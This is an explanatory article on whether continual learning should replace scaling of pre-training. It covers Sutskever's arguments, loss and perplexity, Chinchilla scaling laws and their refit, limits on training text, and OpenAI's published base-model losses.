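# Continual learning as an alternative to scaling pre-training

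## What are pre-training, continual learning and value functions?

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep learning over time, including after its release, while retaining what it learned before. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly lack this ability. They get most of their knowledge from pre-training, one long training run in which a neural network learns to predict the text of a very large corpus, and their developers do not change them after release. In the early 2020s, developers improved models mainly by making that run bigger, with more text, a larger network and more computing power. Some researchers now argue that larger runs will bring smaller improvements, and that systems should keep learning while in use, as people do.

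### Sutskever's argument

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained this view at length. He was chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and now runs a start-up called Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

Sutskever divided the field's recent history into rough periods. From about 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many different ideas. From about 2020 to 2025, which he called the "age of scaling", companies followed a single recipe of using more data and computing power to train larger networks, expecting better results. Firms liked this recipe because it carried little risk, whereas spending on research may yield nothing. Sutskever thinks this period is over, partly because the supply of text is finite. Training runs are also already so large that he believes another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything,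 though he offered no measurement to support that estimate. As evidence that new ideas do not need the largest machines, he recalled that AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, ran on two graphics processors, and that the experiments behind the transformer, the network design of today's language models, used no more than 64. He granted that among companies following the same approach, the one with more computing power has the advantage.

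A few days later he added on X that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) presents this as a retreat, but it is at most a partial one, since he had already told Patel that current methods would keep improving and still not be "it".

Sutskever thinks current models lack reliable generalisation, the ability to use in one setting what they learned in another. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. They pass hard tests, but when a user asks them to fix a bug, they introduce a new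 one, and on the next request they bring back the old one.

Sutskever brought up continual learning while criticizing the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. He said the term arose as a reaction to programs that could play chess and do nothing else, and that pre-training seemed to provide the generality they lacked, because more of it made a model better at nearly everything at once. By that standard a human being is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they rely on continual learning to get what they need. So Sutskever pictures a superintelligence, a system more capable than people across a broad range of tasks, as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows rather little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. After its release, it would go through a period of trial and error on the job.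 Patel restated the idea as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever agreed.

Patel inferred from this that copies of one model could each learn a different job and pool what they had learned, which human workers cannot do. The pooled model might in effect be superintelligent even if it never redesigned itself. Sutskever expected such learners to bring rapid economic growth, but he also expected competition to make companies specialise, because a rival would not want to repeat the work of building expertise that another company already had. Patel objected that the first company to have such a learner could assign one copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument, though his intuition was that it would not happen.

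He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and he declined to describe his method. The forecasting firm FutureSearch noted in about August 2026 that his company, SSI, had released no model, product or paper in more than two years. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts SSI's reported funding at $8 billion. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* quoted an investor as saying that a launch was days away, and unnamed experts speculated that the model would update its weights while reading a document. There is still no confirmed launch, so the thesis can be judged only on its arguments and on other people's experiments.

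### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that store what the network has learned. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. During pre-training, the network predicts the next token again and again across the whole corpus. Each time, the training program checks which token actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The weights come to encode things like the rules of French grammar and the boiling point of water, which nobody enters by hand, because this information improves the predictions.

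The usual measure of progress is the loss, also called log-perplexity: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true token. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it).

Lower is better. Take the sentence "The kettle is hot", count each word as one token, and suppose that a model assigned these probabilities:

| Word | Probability, given the words before it | −ln(probability) |
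|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| kettle | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| hot | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The right-hand column adds up to 9.210, and a quarter of that gives a loss of 2.303. Raising *e* to this power gives a perplexity of 10. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely words. Half of the loss comes from "kettle". If further training raised its probability from 0.01 to 0.04, the loss would fall to 1.956 and the perplexity to about 7.1.

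A model that predicts text better can also compress it into fewer bits. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so the sentence takes 13.3 bits with the original model and 11.3 with the improved one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), therefore describes pre-training as training a compressor.

The loss can never reach zero on ordinary text, because no reader could be certain which word comes next. A kettle, for example, may be hot, old or empty. The part of the loss above this minimum is called the reducible loss, and only this part can be removed by a better model. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way. OpenAI's values fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics,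 wants an AI speed limit* notes that they come from a held-out snapshot of company code, so they cannot be compared with the 2.303 for the kettle sentence or with another company's numbers.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers then do to the model before release. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the model itself has just produced. Pachocki holds that the techniques around pre-training mostly harness intelligence the pre-trained model already has. Sutskever, by contrast, thinks that neither pre-training nor current reinforcement learning produces models that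 generalise as people do.

Developers freeze a model's weights at release, so a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them. The model's behaviour can still change within a conversation, because everything in its input affects its predictions. For example, if a user pastes in a glossary of company jargon, the model will use it. This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the glossary stays in the input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes frozen weights as a good thing given current limitations. If every piece of feedback altered the weights, malicious users could easily turn a model racist, and enough updates even from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training.

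### Three meanings of "continual learning"

In the research literature, "continual learning" usually refers to learning tasks in succession. A network learns task A, then B, then C, and the experimenter tests it on A again. Often its score on A has collapsed, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Researchers can study all of this in a laboratory without users.

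Other people use the phrase for changes to the weights after deployment. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they reason that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. The source is an investor's podcast page, which is good evidence of what the founders intend but not of what their agents can do.

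Sutskever's 15-year-old also needs high sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. A new employee learns a job from a few weeks of instruction and practice, and a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours.

People disagree about whether "continual learning" includes sample efficiency. Those who include it are thinking of human work, where much of the knowledge is private to one firm and circumstances change before anyone can collect thousands of examples. Those who exclude it point out that the standard definitions mention a stream of new data and the retention of old skills, but set no limit on the amount of data. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning, data efficiency and generalisation as separate problems. Patel also separated sample efficiency from continual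 learning when he questioned Sutskever. He asked why models need so much more data than people, and why a researcher can pass on a way of thinking to a junior colleague by showing code and talking, without setting up graded exercises at each stage. Only the second ability seemed to him "more like continual learning".

The narrower usage is safer because a system can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose that a laboratory trains a model on twenty languages in turn, with millions of sentences for each, uses replay so that none is lost, and freezes the weights before release. The model has kept its old skills, but it needed a great deal of data and it learns nothing in use. A shopping site's recommendation system may adjust its weights after every click, yet still need millions of clicks to detect a new fashion and gradually forget last winter's patterns. A factory's inspection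 camera might need only twenty photographs to learn to recognise a new part, but forget the previous part each time it is retrained and keep its weights fixed while in operation. Success in one respect is therefore no evidence of success in another. Sutskever's purpose requires all three at once. A single workplace supplies few examples of any one task, so a model that updates itself there but learns slowly would gain little, and a model that forgot how to write while learning the job would not be useful either.

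### Reward and value function

A person learning on the job must also judge how things are going, often without feedback from anyone else. Reinforcement learning distinguishes two quantities relevant to this judgment, the reward and the value function. The reward is the signal that measures how good an outcome was. The value function estimates, before the outcome is known, how much reward will follow from the present situation.

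In chess, let the reward be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, paid only when the game ends. The value of a position s is then the expected reward from that point on:

V(s) = P(win) × 1 + P(draw) × 0.5.

A player with a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of drawing has a position worth 0.6. She overlooks a threat and loses a rook, and her chances fall to 10 per cent for a win and 10 per cent for a draw, so the position is now worth 0.15. The drop of 0.45 shows that the move was a mistake before any reward arrives. Without a value function, she would have to wait until she lost the game and received a reward of 0, which would apply equally to the blunder and to her good moves.

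Sutskever used the example of a lost chess piece to explain to Patel what the simplest form of reinforcement learning lacks when developers use it to train a language model. The model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function, if an approach to a proof turned out to be hopeless after a thousand steps, that could immediately count against the decision to try it.

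A value function is an estimate and can be wrong. For example, a chess player who judges positions by counting pieces will undervalue a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate. A value function can come from experience, as when a program plays many games and records how positions turned out. It can also be innate, meaning that the genome or a designer specified it before the learner had any experience. An example is the old chess programmer's table that gives nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn. Sutskever suspects that emotions hard-coded by evolution are part of people's value function.

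### What the dispute turns on

The case for continual learning depends largely on the returns to pre-training, meaning how far the loss still falls when a company multiplies its computing power and how much useful ability a given fall brings. Even if both are shrinking, weights may not need to change after release, because a frozen model with a long input and a good set of notes might learn a job well enough. If it could not, developers would need a way to update the weights while the model is in use, without erasing old skills and at a cost that competes with training the next model.

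Sutskever also treats human learning as proof that something better is possible. That inference is weaker if people learn quickly because evolution prepared them, but he replies that they also learn mathematics and coding well, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped. Similarly, it is unclear whether a machine must learn its value function, its sense of doing well or badly, from experience, or whether a designer could supply part of it. It is also unclear how much a developer's pre-release safety tests still reveal about a model that keeps changing after its release.

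## What do scaling laws predict for larger pre-training runs?

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict the loss of a larger one. Developers rely on these predictions because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that loss falls as a power law as the size of the network, the amount of training text or the computing power grows, and that some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in one of these quantities reduces the loss by the same percentage.

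### The Chinchilla formula

Most later work starts from a formula by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and the formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the larger model they then built to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of weights (often called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can go below. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text with a finite number of adjustments to the weights. The sum of these two terms is called the reducible loss.

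The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. A and B set the size of the two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. With a = 0.34, making a network ten times as large multiplies its size term by 10^−0.34, or about 0.46. These constants apply to one way of training networks. Hoffmann and colleagues urged later researchers to find methods with larger exponents. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than any of these models are trained on.

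Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in computation on network size. With ten times as much computation, they would make the network 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that network size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase.

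Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, which developers lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and measured the loss for smaller amounts of text partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Many of their networks also had fewer than 100 million weights, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly as networks grow.

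Chinchilla was a direct test of the new advice. It used the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that dividing computing power between weights and tokens in this new way was equivalent to having 1.75 times the computing power for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and four times for one on the scale of Google's PaLM.

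### Two hundredfold increases

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, so its size term is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.083. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163. Together these give a reducible loss of about 0.25, and adding the floor of 1.69 brings the total to 1.94.

Making both the network and the training text ten times as large takes a hundred times the computing power. This lowers the size term to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, so the reducible loss is about 0.12. Another such increase lowers it to about 0.06. Each hundredfold increase in computing power roughly halves the reducible loss, and each doubling reduces it by about a tenth.

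The published constants contain an error, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had averaged its errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 then added about 13 per cent to the data term for a typical dataset.

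The refit also resolves a contradiction in the original paper. The published formula implies that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but the paper's two other methods supported about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refitted formula also gives about 20. This makes it more credible than the published one, even though it was fitted to only a subset of the data, using losses read from a graph's colours that are accurate only to within about 0.01.

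| Weights | Tokens | Computing power | Reducible loss (published) | Total loss (published) | Reducible loss (refit) | Total loss (refit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 1.937 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.124 | 1.814 | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.062 | 1.752 | 0.030 | 1.848 |

With the refit, each hundredfold increase removes about 56 per cent of the reducible loss instead of 50. But the reducible loss is smaller to begin with, so the two increases together lower the total loss by 0.13 instead of 0.18. The published constants predict a loss of 1.75 for the largest run, which no model could reach if the refitted floor of 1.82 is right.

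Both sets of constants come from models with at most about 16 billion weights, so the lower rows of the table are long extrapolations. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it. The formula's predictions got worse as the difference in computing power between the fitted and predicted runs grew. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla formula with an element of Kaplan's formula. For the furthest extrapolations, this cut the error to about a sixth in one comparison but barely changed it in another. OpenAI's published losses were measured on different text, so they can't be compared with those in this table.

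### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

The table shows that each additional unit of computing power lowers the loss by less. In the published version, the first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.123 and the second by 0.061. The second also takes a hundred times as many additional operations, so each additional operation lowers the loss by about 1/200 as much on average. Any power law with a floor has this shape, so even a run that followed the formula perfectly would show diminishing returns.

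"Diminishing returns" can also refer to how much ability improves for a given fall in loss. The formula has no term for ability, so researchers have to measure it separately. For the step from Gopher to Chinchilla, the formula predicts a fall in loss of only 0.06 with the published constants and 0.03 with the refit, yet the MMLU score rose by 7.6 points. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* that performance on practical tasks also scales predictably, but researchers can only establish such a relation from measured task scores.

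The same improvement in loss could barely affect a model's success on one task and greatly increase it on another. Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the model's error rate per step halves with each hundredfold increase in computing power. If the error rate falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of finishing rises from 13 to 37 per cent. The next halving raises it to 61 per cent, a slightly larger gain even though the error rate fell by only half as much. On a task of 1,000 steps, the same two halvings leave the chance below 1 per cent. Whether error rates actually halve this way has to be measured.

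Finally, people may mean economic worth per dollar. The formula includes the number of operations but not their price. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the formula's computing variable is best understood as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work whose practical cost depends on how efficiently a developer carries it out. If the cost of each operation falls to a tenth, a run with a hundred times as many operations costs ten times as much.

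The benefits of scaling can also have thresholds. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that scaling laws describe poor returns and that progress will soon stall unless the next models speed up AI research or someone finds a new approach. The post's author is unsure whether costly gains are worth paying for, because a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The example concerns the cost of using a model, but the same reasoning applies to training one. To conclude from poor returns in loss that further scaling will soon be uneconomical, Ord needs a further premise about what the lost improvements would have been worth.

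A ratio of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but companies already depart from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they deliberately "overtrain" smaller networks on more text, accepting a somewhat higher loss for the same training cost because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

So one engineer can say that scaling works, because the latest run reached the loss that the formula predicted, while a colleague says that returns are diminishing, because the improvement was half the previous one and cost far more. Both are reading the table correctly. They would disagree about the facts only if one of them claimed that the loss had stopped following the curve, that the new model could do less than expected, or that it would not earn back its cost. Sutskever believes that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not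 transform everything. The formula supports the first claim, but it can't confirm or rule out the second because it doesn't predict what a model will be able to do or what it will be worth.

### How much text is left

The enlarged runs in the table need 14 trillion and 140 trillion tokens, and the formula assumes that all of this text is new to the network. Epoch AI's study *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised that prediction. It estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80 per cent chance that models would begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

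Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain the calculation in the full version of their paper, which they have since rewritten. They start from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimate that the index holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assume that between 10 and 40 per cent of the text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on. They multiply that amount by up to five because a model can usefully be trained on the same text more than once.

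These adjustments account for most of the change since 2022. The first study counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text because it assumed that half must come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for models to train on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate could therefore rise again without any new text if researchers learn to make better use of what already exists.

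The date when developers would need the whole stock of text depends on how much text they use per weight. In 2024 the largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If developers kept to 20 tokens per weight, the stock would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. That is about 85,000 times the computation used for Chinchilla, or roughly two and a half of the hundredfold steps in the table. With five times as much text per weight, developers would need the whole stock by 2027, and with a hundred times as much, by 2025. Meta had used ten times as much for its Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights.

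Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains its own models, went further, saying in a livestream that AI training had already exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* gives no token count to support this. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) also predicts exhaustion by 2028, or 2026 if developers reuse data heavily, but it relies on earlier estimates rather than its own count. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that current trends, including those in data, could continue to 2030. The most credible obstacles it listed were investor sentiment, regulation, chips and energy. The evidence supports a limit that is close at recent rates of growth, but its date is uncertain by several years.

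After reaching the limit, developers could still make some progress by enlarging the network while the text stayed fixed. For a network of 15 trillion weights trained on 300 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the refitted formula gives a reducible loss of 0.023. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would still have a reducible loss of 0.011, which is the data term alone. The reduction is about what a further hundredfold increase in computing power would have brought with unlimited text, and Villalobos and colleagues reach the same figure for the point at which the gains level off. With the published constants, where the data term is larger, the same strategy improves the loss by less than a tenfold increase in computing power would.

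### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla formula gives the same result for 140 trillion new tokens as for 14 trillion tokens read ten times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes the difference explicit by writing the amount of data, D, as the number of unique tokens multiplied by the number of passes (epochs). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) had already replaced D with an "effective" amount of data, in which the value of a repeated token decays exponentially with the number of repetitions.

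Suppose each pass is worth 80 per cent of the one before. Four passes are then worth 2.95 passes over new text (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51). Ten are worth about 4.5, so reading 14 trillion tokens ten times would count as reading about 62 trillion new ones. The total could never exceed five passes' worth, however many times the text was repeated. Muennighoff's team estimated that the actual maximum was between 3 and 15 times the original text, depending on the case, and found that repetition could make up for losing up to three-quarters of the data. Epoch's researchers capped the gain at five times because reaching the highest values would take a very inefficient number of passes.

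Repeating training data too many times can harm a network by making it overfit, learning the particulars of those documents at the expense of patterns that hold in new ones. Exponential decay doesn't account for this harm, because it lets the benefit of a repeated token shrink towards zero but never become negative. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a penalty to the formula that grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the network. Beyond a certain number of passes, which depends on the amount of data, further repetition raises the loss, and the computing power is better used on a larger network. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, reduced the overfitting by about 70 per cent.

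Other researchers assume that the text is fixed and computing power is plentiful, and look for the lowest achievable loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues combine strong measures against overfitting with ensembles, groups of networks trained separately on the same text whose predictions are averaged. Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes. Suppose one network gives two successive words probabilities of 0.04 each, while another gives them 0.01 and 0.16. Each network has an average loss of 3.22 on these words. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.025 and 0.10, which lowers the average loss to 3.00.

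*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that loss keeps falling as computing power increases if some of that power can be used for ensembles, whereas the usual recipes for limited data run into overfitting. Every member of an ensemble has to run whenever somebody uses it, so Kim and colleagues use distillation, in which a single smaller network learns to imitate the group. These methods improve sample efficiency during pre-training, but the finished model's weights can still stay frozen.

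### Synthetic text

Developers can also have models write new training text. Kim and colleagues use a version of this called self-distillation, in which a network learns partly from the output of an earlier network of the same size. At larger scale, synthetic text could in principle remove the limit on the amount of training text, so the important question is what a model can learn from it.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data reliable only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding. This is probably because a program can check a calculation or run code, which lets developers discard wrong answers before training. Developers have no comparable check for an essay on the causes of a war. Musk raised the same difficulty when he asked how anyone could know whether a model had hallucinated (made up) an answer. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, whom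 TRT World also quotes, warned that models trained too heavily on synthetic text bring diminishing returns and can suffer "model collapse", where their output becomes worse, more biased and less creative. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* adds that synthetic text lacks the linguistic diversity of human writing. These objections apply less to checked solutions that supplement human writing than to unchecked text that replaces it.

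The stock also excludes everything except public text. Images and video would add to it, although Villalobos and colleagues expect text to remain the main bottleneck. Private messages and company documents would add more, but the researchers doubt that developers could use this material at scale, because it raises legal problems and is spread across competing firms. A model that learned on the job would process some of this private material, but only a tiny amount compared with pre-training data.

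## Have the returns to pre-training fallen in practice?

In November 2024, several news outlets reported, mostly from unnamed insiders, that new large training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved models less than the companies had hoped. The losses were not published, so outsiders could not tell whether the runs had missed the loss predicted by the scaling law, or had reached it and still produced models that were little better at the work customers pay for.

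A month later Sutskever spoke at NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on machine learning. In Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, a podcast conversation from that December, the co-host Dean Ball summarised the talk as announcing the end of the pre-training era, because developers had run out of internet data. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, corrected him, noting that Sutskever had said pre-training "as we know it" was ending. This weaker claim allows for further progress from new kinds of data or better methods.

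### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. GPT-4 had been far more capable than its predecessors, which strengthened the belief that a much larger model would again be much better. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, treated GPT-4.5 as the test of that belief and concluded that it showed both the power and the limits of pre-trained models.

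OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as a significant leap over all the company's earlier models and emphasises its "built-in thinking", meaning that the system switches automatically between answering quickly and reasoning for longer. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5's reception doesn't show whether larger training runs still improve models, because it did not come from one.

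Google gave a more favourable account of pre-training when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the same month as Sutskever's interview with Patel. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's technical leaders, credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training and wrote that he saw no walls ahead. He had access to Google's measurements, but he was promoting its product, and Google published no loss figures that would let others check his statement.

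### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the progress in these two years came after pre-training. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for o3 and o4-mini that it uses reinforcement learning to train the models to write out their intermediate reasoning in a long chain of thought before they answer. This training works best in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A model trained this way can also spend more computing power on a hard question by writing a longer chain.

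In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. He infers this from the losses OpenAI published in November 2026, which show that its base models of late 2025 predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had. The finished products could do far more than GPT-4, so the improvement must have come later in development. The inference is reasonable for OpenAI, but there is no comparable evidence for Google or Anthropic.

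This is harder to express as a percentage, because reasoning training depends on the base model it starts from. Pachocki recalls that GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, which prompted OpenAI to develop the ability deliberately. Raschka (2026) describes a similar dependence in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, where pre-training gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

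When a base model and its reasoning training both improve results, the share of the gain credited to post-training depends on which is counted first, and that choice is arbitrary. Suppose a base model solves 10 per cent of a set of problems, and 40 per cent after reasoning training. A better base model solves 20 per cent before the same training and 80 per cent after it. Going from the first base model without the training to the better one with it adds 70 percentage points. The training accounts for 30 of those points if it is counted first and 60 if the better base model is, so post-training's share is either 43 or 86 per cent. The order matters little when the base model hardly changes, as at OpenAI before 2026, but a great deal when both improve together.

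### OpenAI publishes its losses

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) gives losses for OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI had never disclosed such values before, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki published them to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, but they are also the best public record of whether pre-training has kept improving.

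The test material is held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on these figures more than on any others. He admitted that a test on code reveals little about the general capability of early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the true token | What Pachocki associates with it |
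|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities he cannot specify |

The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, calculated from the loss. Small differences in it add up over a long text. To encode a 1,000-token file, an ideal code would need about 1,313 bits at GPT-4's loss and about 1,096 bits at a loss of 0.76, roughly a sixth fewer.

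Most of this improvement came late. On thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The losses began to fall with GPT-5.3 and had dropped very far by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has an even lower loss. Free Press Journal reports that, in a footnote, OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to the automation of its research.

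GPT-4.5 is an exception to the flat stretch. thezvi observes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So the large pre-training run behind GPT-4.5 apparently produced a better predictor of text, and any disappointment with the model must have had another cause, such as its price or its lack of reasoning training. The similarity also suggests that the losses of OpenAI's other models stayed flat partly because the company chose not to build them at that size.

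Soon afterwards, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company's base model MAI-2 had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, which Microsoft used with permission. He said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He considered the two numbers directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The test may still favour OpenAI, whose models could have learned the habits of the company's programmers from its other code. Either way, a second developer has reached a loss well below GPT-4's.

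### Does a lower loss explain the mathematics?

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the groundbreaking results began when the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which then solved, one after another, questions his colleagues had long thought about. He thinks deep-learning research could change just as suddenly.

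While thezvi accepts this account of events, he doubts that it establishes the cause. Reinforcement learning and the tools around a model improve over the same period that losses fall, so abilities would rise even if lower losses contributed little. A developer could isolate the effect of loss by giving identical post-training to base models with losses of, say, 0.91 and 0.76 and testing both on the same problems. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

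Pachocki himself says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. His thresholds therefore describe what happened, and a critic could not have used them in 2025 to predict that mathematical ability would appear at a loss of 0.76 instead of 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. If a corpus repeats a popular misconception, a model that predicts the corpus well will assign the misconception a high probability.

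### Tokenizers and measurement artefacts

The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 could be partly due to a change of tokenizer. OpenAI used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It moved to o200k, which has about 200,000, with GPT-4o in 2024. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file contains fewer of them and each is harder to predict. According to thezvi, some readers worry that the chart does not correct for the change.

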